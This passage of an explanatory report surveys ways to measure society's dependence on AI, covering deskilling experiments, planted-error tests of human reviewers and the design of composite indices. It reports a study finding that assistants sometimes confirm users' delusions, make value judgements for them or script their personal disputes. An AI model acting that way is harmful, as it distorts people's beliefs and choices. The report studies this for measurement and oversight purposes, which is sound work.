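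The first is the easiest to collect, but copies of the same model may not behave alike, and different kinds of AI can respond differently to one another. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated AI investors that had to decide whether to withdraw their money. Investors that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run. Those that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied and was hard to predict. Anyone using a count of firms that share a model would therefore also need to know the type of AI, because the danger may depend on it as much as on the number of users.

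Cause and effect are hard to separate with the second proxy. Firms may adopt AI trading because a market is volatile, in which case adoption and volatility would rise together even if AI had no influence on prices. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying moments when AI use changes for reasons unrelated to volatility, such as an outage.

### Influence over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence over the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking the share of popular content made by people rather than AI, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become. The political measures are AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the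 complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it.

Few of these have an established measure. Companies don't publish what share of their major decisions AI makes, and they might disagree about what counts as a decision. The complexity of legislation is easier to measure, but it could increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

Researchers have come furthest in measuring AI's influence on individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values.

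A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. For example, an assistant might confirm a delusion, decide for the user whether a partner is a bad person, or write every message in a personal dispute. Claude models classified the conversations in two stages. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from none to severe.

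Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and actions was less common, but each rate was still above one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

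The rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Software made up around 40 per cent of all use, which lowers the overall average and makes it understate the rate for topics such as relationships.

Such low rates are sensitive to classification errors. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated severe would still count as within one level. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise.

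To look for a trend, they classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics cannot fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 300 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, the 300 complaints disappear and the disempowering share rises from 5 to about 7 per cent, even though the number of disempowering conversations is unchanged.

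The study also has a scale for reliance on AI, the closest thing to a direct measure of dependence in individuals. It ranges from people who use AI as one tool among many and function normally without it to people who cannot get through the day without it. In a sample of 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter of users appeared to have no working support from other people. However, the scale depends on what users write, and people who have never lost access to AI may not know that they would struggle without it. The scale also does not measure dependence in organisations.

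Sharma and colleagues do not treat reliance, or the loss of a skill, as disempowerment in itself. They give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation, and who by their definition has lost nothing essential. A ship's crew in the same position would still be dependent, because they might be unable to find their way if the satellites failed. An authority therefore needs to measure disempowerment and dependence separately.

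### Use and disempowerment

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online essay, objects that many proposed measures cannot distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might have lost control of their software, or they might be getting more done. The objection applies to several measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, and they list this distinction among the open research questions. It also applies to the indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society that the website *Tracking AI Influence* collects.

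The simplest remedy the essay suggests is to supplement adoption figures with interviews and other studies of people who use AI in a particular way. It also suggests formal measures of power, which estimate how well someone could achieve a wide range of possible goals from their present position. But a person with a powerful tool isn't very powerful if they don't know how to use it, so the essay also suggests testing whether people can predict what a system will do.

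People could also report whether they feel disempowered, but the feedback data from Sharma and colleagues suggest that self-reports would miss many cases because people may not notice the harm. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential more positively than average. Even those who seemed to have acted on distorted beliefs gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they still held the beliefs. Ratings were lower only where people had acted against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret.

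The most promising suggestion is to test human overseers with deliberate errors. Suppose a loan officer approves 99 per cent of an AI system's credit decisions. That rate could mean that the system is very good or that she has stopped checking. Her bank can find out whether she is checking by secretly adding 50 bad decisions. If she catches 45, she is still supervising the system, but if she catches three, she is not.

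A reader of the essay replied that such tests would mostly find the kinds of failure that testers expect. The tests could also miss failures caused by the organisation, such as managers who learn of an error but do nothing for fear of legal liability. A bank could detect some of these organisational failures by recording whether the loan officer noticed the planted decisions, and also whether anyone corrected them and how quickly.

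### How the measures compare

The closeness ratings below are judgements. Low means a measure shows only that people use AI. Medium means it shows one condition that makes losing AI harmful. High means it bears directly on whether people could manage without a supplier or without AI, or could still check AI's work.

| Measure | Coverage | Frequency | Closeness to dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | Broad: US businesses, though uneven for the largest financial firms | High: every two weeks | Low |
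| Gallup survey | Broad: US employees | Fairly high: quarterly | Low |
| Eurostat survey | Broad: EU businesses | Moderate: yearly | Low |
| AI patents and job advertisements | Broad, but indirect | High | Low |
| Anthropic's automation share | Narrow: one company's users | Moderate: several times a year | Low to medium: shows delegation |
| HHI for models or cloud computing | Narrow: few markets have full data | Low: every two years in the British surveys | Medium: shows how many users one failure could affect |
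| Lag of open-weight models | Broad, but varies by task | High: changes with each new model | Medium: shows whether a substitute exists |
| Registers of critical AI services | Narrow: supervised financial firms in some countries | Low: yearly at most | Medium: shows how much harm a failure could do |
| Time and cost of switching | Very narrow: authorities rarely ask | Low | High for dependence on one supplier |
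| Reliance scale in *Who's in Charge?* | Narrow: users of one assistant | Low: one week, plus a year of rated conversations | High for individuals, but inferred from what they write |
| Planted errors | Very narrow: individual organisations | As often as an organisation runs them | High for the ability to check AI's decisions |

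## How can lost ability to work without AI be measured?

Adoption and concentration figures can show how many people an AI failure would affect. The harm also depends on how much those people can do without AI, so tests of unaided work come closest to measuring AI dependence. These tests are also the scarcest evidence. AI companies record usage automatically, but to measure unaided work, someone has to take the AI away and grade the results.

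Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, compares evidence from usage records and experiments. Usage records cover millions of conversations but don't show whether the users could have done the work themselves. Experiments can show this, but they rarely have more than about a thousand participants, most of them students or other learners. Fan found no study that linked people's everyday use of a general-purpose assistant to their own later unaided performance on any meaningful scale.

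It is also unclear what "lost ability" should mean. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect", which compares people's decisions after AI is removed with the decisions they would have made if they had never had it. If the effect is negative, it is called deskilling. An authority worried about dependence needs a simpler figure: how well people can work without AI today. If a bank replaces its retiring loan officers with recruits who have always used AI, it becomes less able to work without AI even though nobody has lost a skill. The skilling effect is still useful for finding out whether AI use is the cause.

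### Before and after a period of AI use

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared the doctors' unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

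AI may not have been the cause. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill among endoscopists after a period of AI use. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. They measured the percentage of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after it. For the seven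 less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

This doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. Without adjustment for differences between patients, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would lower a rate of 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent. The two studies also differ in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it in their other procedures. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, people would do worst in the first days of an outage, and a test several months later would miss the problem.

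### Skills that people are still learning

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about causes, but most test people who are learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, while the others averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on debugging, a skill people need to catch AI's mistakes. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

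*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants tried 11 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers. Both groups then tried three more without AI. The AI group solved 71 per cent of these and the control group 77 per cent. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent, and the AI group also skipped more questions. An earlier fractions experiment found a larger gap, but its rules for excluding participants may have kept more weak solvers in the AI group.

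The effect Liu and colleagues found is unlikely to be lost ability, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The control group had just practised, while most of the AI group had asked for answers. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so they do not know how long the effect lasts.

Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve with or without AI, then asked them to explain its cause without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI scored higher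 on a test where AI was not allowed, though they were more likely to break the rules on that test. Part of the gain remained a week later. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found gains in exams that students mostly took on paper under supervision.

The effects are easier to compare in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. An effect of −0.74 means the average AI user scored lower than about 77 per cent of the people without AI.

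| Study | Participants | Test without AI | Effect of earlier AI use (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Quiz straight afterwards | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 adults after exclusions | Three questions straight afterwards | −0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues, largest fractions experiment | 585 adults after exclusions | Three problems straight afterwards | −0.20 |
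| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults | Questions straight afterwards | +0.17 for the less educated; no significant effect for the rest |
| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | Students | Test after one study session | About +0.25 |
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | Students | Mostly supervised exams | +0.32 |

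Much of the variation probably depends on whether the AI or the user does the thinking. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to an ordinary chatbot improved their maths practice by 48 per cent but lowered their later exam scores by 17 per cent. When the same model gave hints instead of answers, exam scores did not detectably fall. Fan also reviews a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 adults practised empathic communication with AI feedback on their attempts and improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

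Smaller changes in design also matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles used AI more when requests cost less, and that those who asked for help did worse after it was removed, though they may already have been weaker solvers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gave users feedback meant to help them decide when to rely on AI. Without AI, these users scored close to, but no higher than, people who had never had it.

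An authority therefore can't estimate lost ability from hours of use, since the same number of hours can build a skill or replace it. It has to test people under supervision. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 and 25 per cent of the group told to work without AI used it anyway, in the second case despite a strict warning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) shows how much unsupervised AI use can distort test results. After ChatGPT's release, students in supervised maths tests did worse on questions that AI could easily answer, compared with other questions. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to those questions rose by 85 per cent, so these tests alone would have suggested that the students were learning more.

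### Taking AI away from people at work

A planned break from AI shows how people cope with a whole day's work rather than a single test. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work without chatbots for four days and record each moment when they wanted one. In 200 diary entries and follow-up interviews, participants described putting off tasks, abandoning some and accepting lower standards in others. Several had underestimated how long their work would take. Some also understood their work better or found that other people gave more useful help than the chatbot.

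Oh and colleagues interpret the problems as the result of people reorganising their work around AI, rather than losing skill. If a hospital's letters go out late, patients are affected the same way in either case. But the remedies differ, because training won't help staff who know how to write the letters but no longer have time.

Tests of how well people work without AI probably understate dependence when they rely on volunteers, because the people and firms that would struggle most have the strongest reason to refuse. One student who joined such a study said she would not have done so in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

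It also matters whether people know in advance that they will have to work without AI. In a 2026 laboratory experiment, 71 American undergraduates did timed reasoning and writing tasks. Some had ChatGPT, some never expected it, and some expected it but lost access through a staged IT fault. The last group wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected AI. When the researchers then offered an "advanced" AI secretly designed to give wrong answers, this group was also more likely to accept its answers. The results are preliminary, with only about 24 students per group, but they suggest that people who lose AI unexpectedly may do worse than people who never expected it.

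### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Planted errors can show whether people are still checking AI's work, but a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every one. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore recommend also counting false alarms and combining the two in a standard measure of detection:

$$d'=z(\text{share of errors caught})-z(\text{share of correct cases flagged})$$

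The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. A reviewer who flags cases at random scores 0. Suppose one loan officer catches 90 per cent of the planted errors but also flags 40 per cent of the sound decisions, while another catches 80 per cent and flags only 5 per cent. The first scores about 1.5 and the second about 2.5, so the second is much better at telling good decisions from bad, despite catching fewer errors.

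Testing reviewers with and without their usual AI tools can separate two problems. Reviewers who miss errors only when the AI is on are probably trusting it too much, while those who also miss them when it is off may lack the skill to take over. In Gan and Gan's example, 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases give a standard error of about 0.25, which is small enough to tell the two loan officers apart but too large to detect a slight decline over a few months.

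Some regulators already require people in critical jobs to keep practising. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and take an operating test every year. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI's work, requiring enough practice to reach a chosen detection rate.

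### Asking people how much they rely on AI

Questionnaires are much cheaper than tests. A study by Oh and colleagues used part of one, LLM-D12, to measure how much participants depended on chatbots to get things done, on a scale from 6 to 36. A content creator who used chatbots more than 20 times a day had the lowest score, 16. An English teacher who used them 6 to 10 times a day scored 26.

Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, also found that frequency of use did not distinguish between four types of reliance among 382 students at an American university. Strategic users, about a third of the students, kept control of their ideas and checked what the AI wrote. Dependent users, who let the AI do the thinking, made up 4.5 per cent. Hossain also found that existing outcome scales tend to measure how much students say AI helps them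 achieve. Strategic users scored lowest on these scales because they gave the AI less to do. A government that used such a scale to measure ability might rate its most independent writers as the weakest.

People are poor judges of their own ability, so better questions would not solve the whole problem. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, AI raised students' test scores but not their ratings of their own knowledge. Questionnaires could still help an authority decide where to test first.

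### Does a lost skill matter if AI keeps working?

Losing the ability to work without a tool often doesn't matter. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of calculators, which have made people slower at mental arithmetic. Few people mind, because calculators are very reliable, the lost skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Keeping up an unused skill also takes time and money. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, the organisation with the best automated checker lets its staff's skills decline but misses only 8.8 per cent of errors in the long run, compared with 15 per cent for the organisation with the worst checker, which keeps its staff in practice.

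In the same simulation, the first organisation misses 41 per cent of errors while the checkers are out of action, and the second misses 23 per cent. These figures depend on invented assumptions, but it is plausible that as AI improves, organisations have less reason to maintain people's skills, so a failure does more harm.

Ibrahim and colleagues reject the comparison with calculators because chatbots are not yet reliable across the many fields in which people use them, and because they may weaken broad abilities such as critical thinking and judgement. The first reason loses force as AI improves, but the second still holds because people need those abilities to tell whether the AI is still reliable. A supplier can also withdraw a model that works perfectly.

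The right answer depends on the task. If a marketing team can wait a week for its AI to be restored, long-run performance matters most and the lost skill may be of little concern. A hospital has to treat patients even during its worst outage, so its staff need a minimum level of skill even if maintaining it costs more than it saves on average.

### An indicator of unaided work

For essential functions, an authority could measure fallback capacity as the share of essential tasks that a random sample of teams completes to standard in a day without AI. The test would work as follows:

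1. The authority lists the tasks that each function, such as payments or emergency calls, must complete on the day, and sets a minimum standard and deadline for each.
2. It picks teams at random from all the organisations that perform these functions and requires them to take part.
3. With little notice, it turns off their AI, including any built into other software, and monitors their computers to make sure they don't use it.
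4. The teams work with their own staff only. In a real failure, other teams would need their staff too.
5. Independent assessors grade the work without knowing whether the team had AI. Postponed and unfinished tasks count as failures, and so does any checking task in which the team misses a planted error.
6. The same teams do a comparable day's work with AI, since few teams finish everything even then.

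Suppose 200 teams complete 96 per cent of their tasks with AI and 72 per cent without it. If the teams' unaided results have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the margin of error on the 72 per cent is about 3.5 points. A fall of 5 points by the next year's test would be just large enough to detect.

The average could hide serious weaknesses. A result of 72 per cent might mean that every team completes about three quarters of its tasks, or that more than a quarter of teams complete none. The authority should therefore publish results for each function, along with the share of teams that complete less than half of their tasks.

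Hospitals could not safely run this test on real patients unsupervised, so their staff could work through copies of recent cases, or treat patients while a supervisor with access to AI stood ready to step in. Each intervention by the supervisor would count as a failure.

A one-day test also provides little evidence of how teams would cope with a long failure. Unfinished work would pile up and staff would tire, though they might also relearn some forgotten skills. The authority could run a week-long test with a few teams to see which effect was stronger. It should draw a new sample each year and vary the tasks, so that teams can't prepare for a few familiar exercises. If the chance of selection leads teams to practise all their essential work without AI, the indicator will rise because fallback capacity has improved.

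## How could the measures be combined into one index?

An authority that tracks AI use, supplier concentration and fallback capacity will often see some measures worsen while others improve. A composite indicator weights the measures and combines them into one number. Financial authorities have built several, and the good ones predict crises better than any single component. But most of the design choices that make them work well depend on a record of past crises.

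### Weights that predict crises

The European Central Bank's domestic systemic risk indicator combines six signs of a financial boom. Detken, Fahr and Lang (2018), in *Predicting the likelihood and severity of financial crises over the medium term*, describe how the ECB builds it:

1. Choose the kinds of risk to cover. The ECB took five that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends, including overpriced property and heavy debt burdens.
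2. Test many candidate indicators of each kind and keep the one that best predicted past crises. Credit is the exception, with two indicators.
3. Put the indicators on a common scale. The ECB subtracts each indicator's median and divides by its standard deviation, using the figures for all countries and years together.
4. Multiply each indicator by a weight and add the results.

The ECB sets the weights with a regression. It marks every quarter from 12 to 5 quarters before a crisis with a 1 and every other quarter with a 0, then finds the weighted sum of the six indicators that best fits these marks.

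| Component | Weight (%) |
|---|---|
| Two-year change in the ratio of bank credit to GDP | 36 |
| Current account balance (a deficit counts as risk) | 20 |
| Three-year change in house prices relative to incomes | 17 |
| Three-year growth in share prices | 17 |
| Two-year change in the debt service ratio | 5 |
| Two-year growth in total credit | 5 |

The ECB sets a minimum weight of 5 per cent, so the regression alone would probably have given the last two components less. The debt service ratio predicts crises well by itself, but its weight is low probably because it overlaps with bank credit and adds little once bank credit is included. Koponen (2024) found a similar overlap in *Constructing a composite indicator to assess cyclical systemic risks*, a study for the Bank of Finland. Leaving out the credit-to-GDP gap hardly affected her composite's performance, while an indicator of external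 balance was crucial.

For domestic crises, the ECB's composite has an AUC of 0.88, against 0.84 for the best single indicator. The advantage is larger in a forward test that starts in 2000. For an official who weights missed crises and false alarms equally, the composite achieved 52 per cent of the benefit of a perfect model, and the best single indicator achieved 38 per cent. Macrosynergy's *Signaling systemic risk*, which quotes at length from *Anticipating the bust* (2019), a longer ECB study by Lang, Izzo and colleagues, reports that the composite still performs well when its weights are estimated only from data available at the time. But only five of the 19 domestic crises with enough data came before the global financial crisis, so the weights depend heavily on one episode.

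The BIS combines indicators more simply, by requiring two warnings instead of one. In the version Aldasoro and colleagues tested, a debt indicator must pass its threshold and the property price gap must have exceeded 11 at some point in the previous three years. This lowered the credit gap's noise-to-signal ratio from 26 to 21 per cent, but it also lowered the share of crises predicted from 80 to 68 per cent. For the debt service ratio, the noise-to-signal ratio fell from 22 to 12 per cent.

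Without past crises, an authority could still choose which kinds of risk to include and put the indicators on a common scale, but it could not find out which indicator of each kind predicts best, how much weight to give each or where to set the threshold.

### Weights based on correlation

The ECB also has a composite that needs no list of crises. Kremer, Lo Duca and Holló introduced the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress, or CISS, in 2012. It combines 15 measures of stress in financial markets, such as how much share prices swing and how much extra interest risky borrowers pay. Chavleishvili and Kremer (2021), in *Measuring Systemic Financial Stress and its Risks for Growth*, present a daily version. They replace each reading with its rank in the measure's own history, so that 0.9 means at least as high as 90 per cent of readings. If $z_i$ is the rank of measure $i$ and $\rho_{ij}$ is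 the recent correlation between the ranks of measures $i$ and $j$, then

$$\text{CISS}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}z_i\,z_j\,\rho_{ij}$$

Suppose there are only two measures, both at 0.9. If they have moved together perfectly, the index is 0.81. If they have moved independently, the terms that pair one measure with the other are zero, and the index is about 0.41. A plain average would be 0.9 in both cases. The formula comes from portfolio theory, in which a set of investments is riskier if they tend to lose value together.

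The original CISS also weighted each market by how well stress in it predicted industrial production. Chavleishvili and Kremer replaced these weights with equal ones, partly because people often saw them as arbitrary. They test the index against GDP growth instead of a list of crises. *CISS of death* (2025) reports that the index predicts the low end of the range of growth better than other financial indicators.

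The CISS is a coincident measure, however, and its correlation-based weights would make little sense for AI dependence. Stress that starts to move together in two markets is probably spreading, whereas AI use and supplier concentration may simply be growing at the same time. The correlations also need frequent data. In the daily CISS, about 96 per cent of the weight falls on the latest 20 trading days, and an annual survey would take 20 years to supply as many readings. Ranks are also a problem for a series that rises every year, because each new reading is the highest so far and scores 1.

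The method would suit a gauge of AI failures in progress, if hospitals, payment systems and other services reported disruption every day.

### What would play the part of credit and GDP?

Dividing credit by GDP compares what people owe with the income they have to repay it. The closest equivalent for AI is to divide the essential work that relies on AI by fallback capacity, which is how much of that kind of work the available staff could take on if AI stopped.

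Suppose a country's emergency services receive 10,000 calls a day and rely on AI to handle 6,000 of them. If the AI failed, staff could take on 4,000 of those calls, and the other 2,000 would go unanswered. The ratio of calls handled by AI to calls staff could take over is 6,000/4,000, or 1.5.

This ratio has an important advantage over credit-to-GDP because its threshold of 1 can be interpreted without data from past crises. A value above 1 means that some work would stop if AI became unavailable. Data from past crises would still be needed to estimate how likely such a failure is and how large a shortfall a country can bear.

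The two ratios also differ in what a falling denominator means. Supervisors treat a jump in the credit ratio as misleading if it happened only because GDP fell. But an authority should want to detect a jump in the AI ratio that happened because experienced staff left.

The ratio exaggerates changes when fallback capacity is small. If staff could take on 500 calls instead of 1,000, the ratio would double from 6 to 12, but unanswered calls would rise only from 5,000 to 5,500. It is clearer to publish unanswered calls as a share of all calls. That share would rise from 50 to 55 per cent. The authority should calculate this share separately for each function, because spare tax clerks cannot answer emergency calls. If several services plan to borrow the same staff, the authority should count them only once.

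*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a different ratio, which divides the quality of the AI's work alone by the quality of what a person and the AI produce together. It treats values between 0.8 and 1 as a sign that the AI dominates. If the AI alone scores 90 and the pair scores 100, the ratio is 0.9, whether the person working alone would score 80 or 10. The ratio is therefore useful for studying oversight, because it measures what people add while the AI is running, but it doesn't measure how well people could work without it.

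### Why a gap from trend fails for now

An authority could compare AI reliance with its own trend, as the credit gap does for debt. But chatbots came into wide use only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so there are about four years of data. Over such a short period, the heavily smoothed Hodrick-Prescott trend used for credit is almost a straight line.

The table shows three invented countries. In each, 40 per cent of essential work relies on AI by the fourth year. The gap is the last reading minus the value of the best-fitting straight line in that year.

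| Path of AI reliance | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Gap in year 4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Doubling | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | +4.0 |
| Slowing | 5 | 25 | 35 | 40 | −3.5 |

In the steady country, the trend accounts for the whole rise, so the gap stays at zero however dependent the country becomes. In the doubling country, the gap is positive every year from the third, and it would reach 13 points in year 5 if the doubling continued. Because that warning would always be on, it wouldn't help in deciding when to act. The slowing country may be the most worrying case. Adoption usually slows once most people have adopted, so the gap would turn negative just as reliance approached its peak.

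The BIS minimum of ten years would not fully solve this. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that errors caused by a series' starting date can take 20 years to disappear. These errors are largest when a series starts near the top or bottom of a cycle, and data on generative AI start near zero, at the beginning of a boom. Changes in definition also cause lasting errors. If a new method of compiling the figures raises a ratio by 10 points overnight, the gap takes more than 20 years to recover fully, and surveys of AI use will probably need rewording more than once in that time.

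The ECB's composite uses changes over two or three years instead of trends. An authority could already calculate such changes for AI, but it would also need to know how large a change is unusual. Detken and colleagues considered only indicators with at least 1,500 quarterly readings, which would take 22 countries about 17 years to collect. In the meantime, comparing countries would show where reliance is growing fastest, but a country that had already handed all its essential work to AI would show no change.

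For now, an index would have to use levels, such as the share of essential tasks that cannot resume without AI, which have a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The ECB's method of subtracting the median and dividing by the standard deviation would lose that fixed scale. If authorities recalculated the median and standard deviation every year and the share rose by 30 percentage points in every country, no country's score would change.

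### Adding or multiplying

Consider two more invented countries, each with three measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Use: share of essential tasks that use AI | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Concentration: largest supplier's share of those tasks | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| No fallback: share of those tasks that cannot resume without AI | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | **0.62** |
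| **Product** | **0.12** | **0.04** |

The average makes B look more dependent, and the product makes A look about three times as dependent as B.

Averaging assumes that a rise in one measure adds the same danger whatever the others are. A low score on one measure can therefore offset a high score on another, which the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) calls compensability. If B trained its staff until every task could resume without AI, its average would still be 0.60, far above A's.

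Multiplying the measures assumes that the danger exists only where all three conditions are present, so a zero on any measure makes the index zero. Here the product is also the share of essential tasks lost if the largest supplier fails and its customers cannot switch to another. That share is 12 per cent for A and 4 per cent for B. This makes the index easier to defend than an average, because a drill or a real outage could prove it wrong.

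The 12 per cent is only an estimate, because it assumes that tasks without a fallback are spread evenly among suppliers. A's actual loss could be anywhere from zero, if all the largest supplier's customers had a fallback, to 24 per cent, if none did. B's could be anywhere from zero to 4.5 per cent. An authority should therefore record the three facts together for each task or function, and multiply national figures only if it has no better data.

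The right formula also depends on the event:

- If all suppliers fail at once, concentration no longer matters. The loss is use times the share without a fallback, or 30 per cent in A and 4.5 per cent in B.
- If the largest supplier's model makes the same mistake everywhere and nobody notices, fallback capacity doesn't help. The exposure is use times concentration, or 24 per cent of essential tasks in A and 81 per cent in B.

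A is in more danger from an outage and B from a shared error. A single index could not show both facts, so it is better to have one index for each event.

One compromise between adding and multiplying is the geometric mean, here the cube root of the product, which gives 0.49 for A and 0.34 for B. A high score can still partly make up for a low one, but a very low score reduces the geometric mean more than it would reduce an average. *Sovereign AI* (2025), which models how countries manage their dependence on others for AI, uses a weighted sum for its index but includes complementarity between the components in its model. An authority could also copy the BIS and issue a warning only when both use and the share without a fallback exceed set limits, though it would have to choose the limits by judgement.

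### Choosing weights without crises

Most composite indicators give every component the same weight. The OECD handbook warns that this can hide a lack of evidence for the weights. Equal weighting also gives more influence to whatever is measured most often. If an index included three surveys of AI use and one test of unaided work, use would make up three quarters of the index. Grouping the surveys and weighting the groups equally would fix this, but someone would have to choose the groups.

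Principal components analysis sets the weights from the data by finding the weighted sum that captures the most variation between countries. Suppose two surveys of AI use have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and neither is correlated with fallback capacity. The first principal component weights the two surveys equally and captures 63 per cent of the variation, but it gives no weight to fallback capacity, the measure closest to dependence. The method makes more sense for financial stress, because a panic moves many prices at once and the index is meant to measure that shared movement. The method is also unreliable when there are few countries relative to the number of indicators.

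Experts can set the weights by budget allocation, in which each expert divides a fixed number of points, such as 100, among the indicators according to what they think matters. The OECD handbook recommends this method for at most 10 to 12 indicators, since people struggle to compare more. Experts may also misunderstand what a weight does. In an average, the weights determine how much a fall in one measure offsets a rise in another. If concentration and the share without a fallback have equal weights, a 10-point rise in one cancels a 10-point fall in the other. It would be better to ask experts whether they accept that trade-off than how important each measure is.

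Expert weights seem the best of the three for AI dependence, because experts can at least give reasons that others can dispute. But no crisis has yet shown any of the experts to be wrong, and they could agree because they share an assumption.

### Checks that an index should publish

The ranking of A and B changes easily:

| Method | Country A | Country B | More dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.62 | B |
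| Average without use | 0.45 | 0.48 | B |
| Average without concentration | 0.55 | 0.48 | A |
| Average without the fallback measure | 0.50 | 0.90 | B |
| Average with half the weight on the fallback measure | 0.50 | 0.48 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.49 | 0.34 | A |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.04 | A |

If the other two weights are equal, the average ranks A higher once the fallback measure has more than 47 per cent of the weight. Measurement error in the fallback tests hardly matters here. If each country's share without a fallback could be wrong by 3.5 points either way, the product would be between 0.11 and 0.13 for A and between 0.01 and 0.07 for B. A larger sample of tests would narrow these ranges but would not show which country is more dependent.

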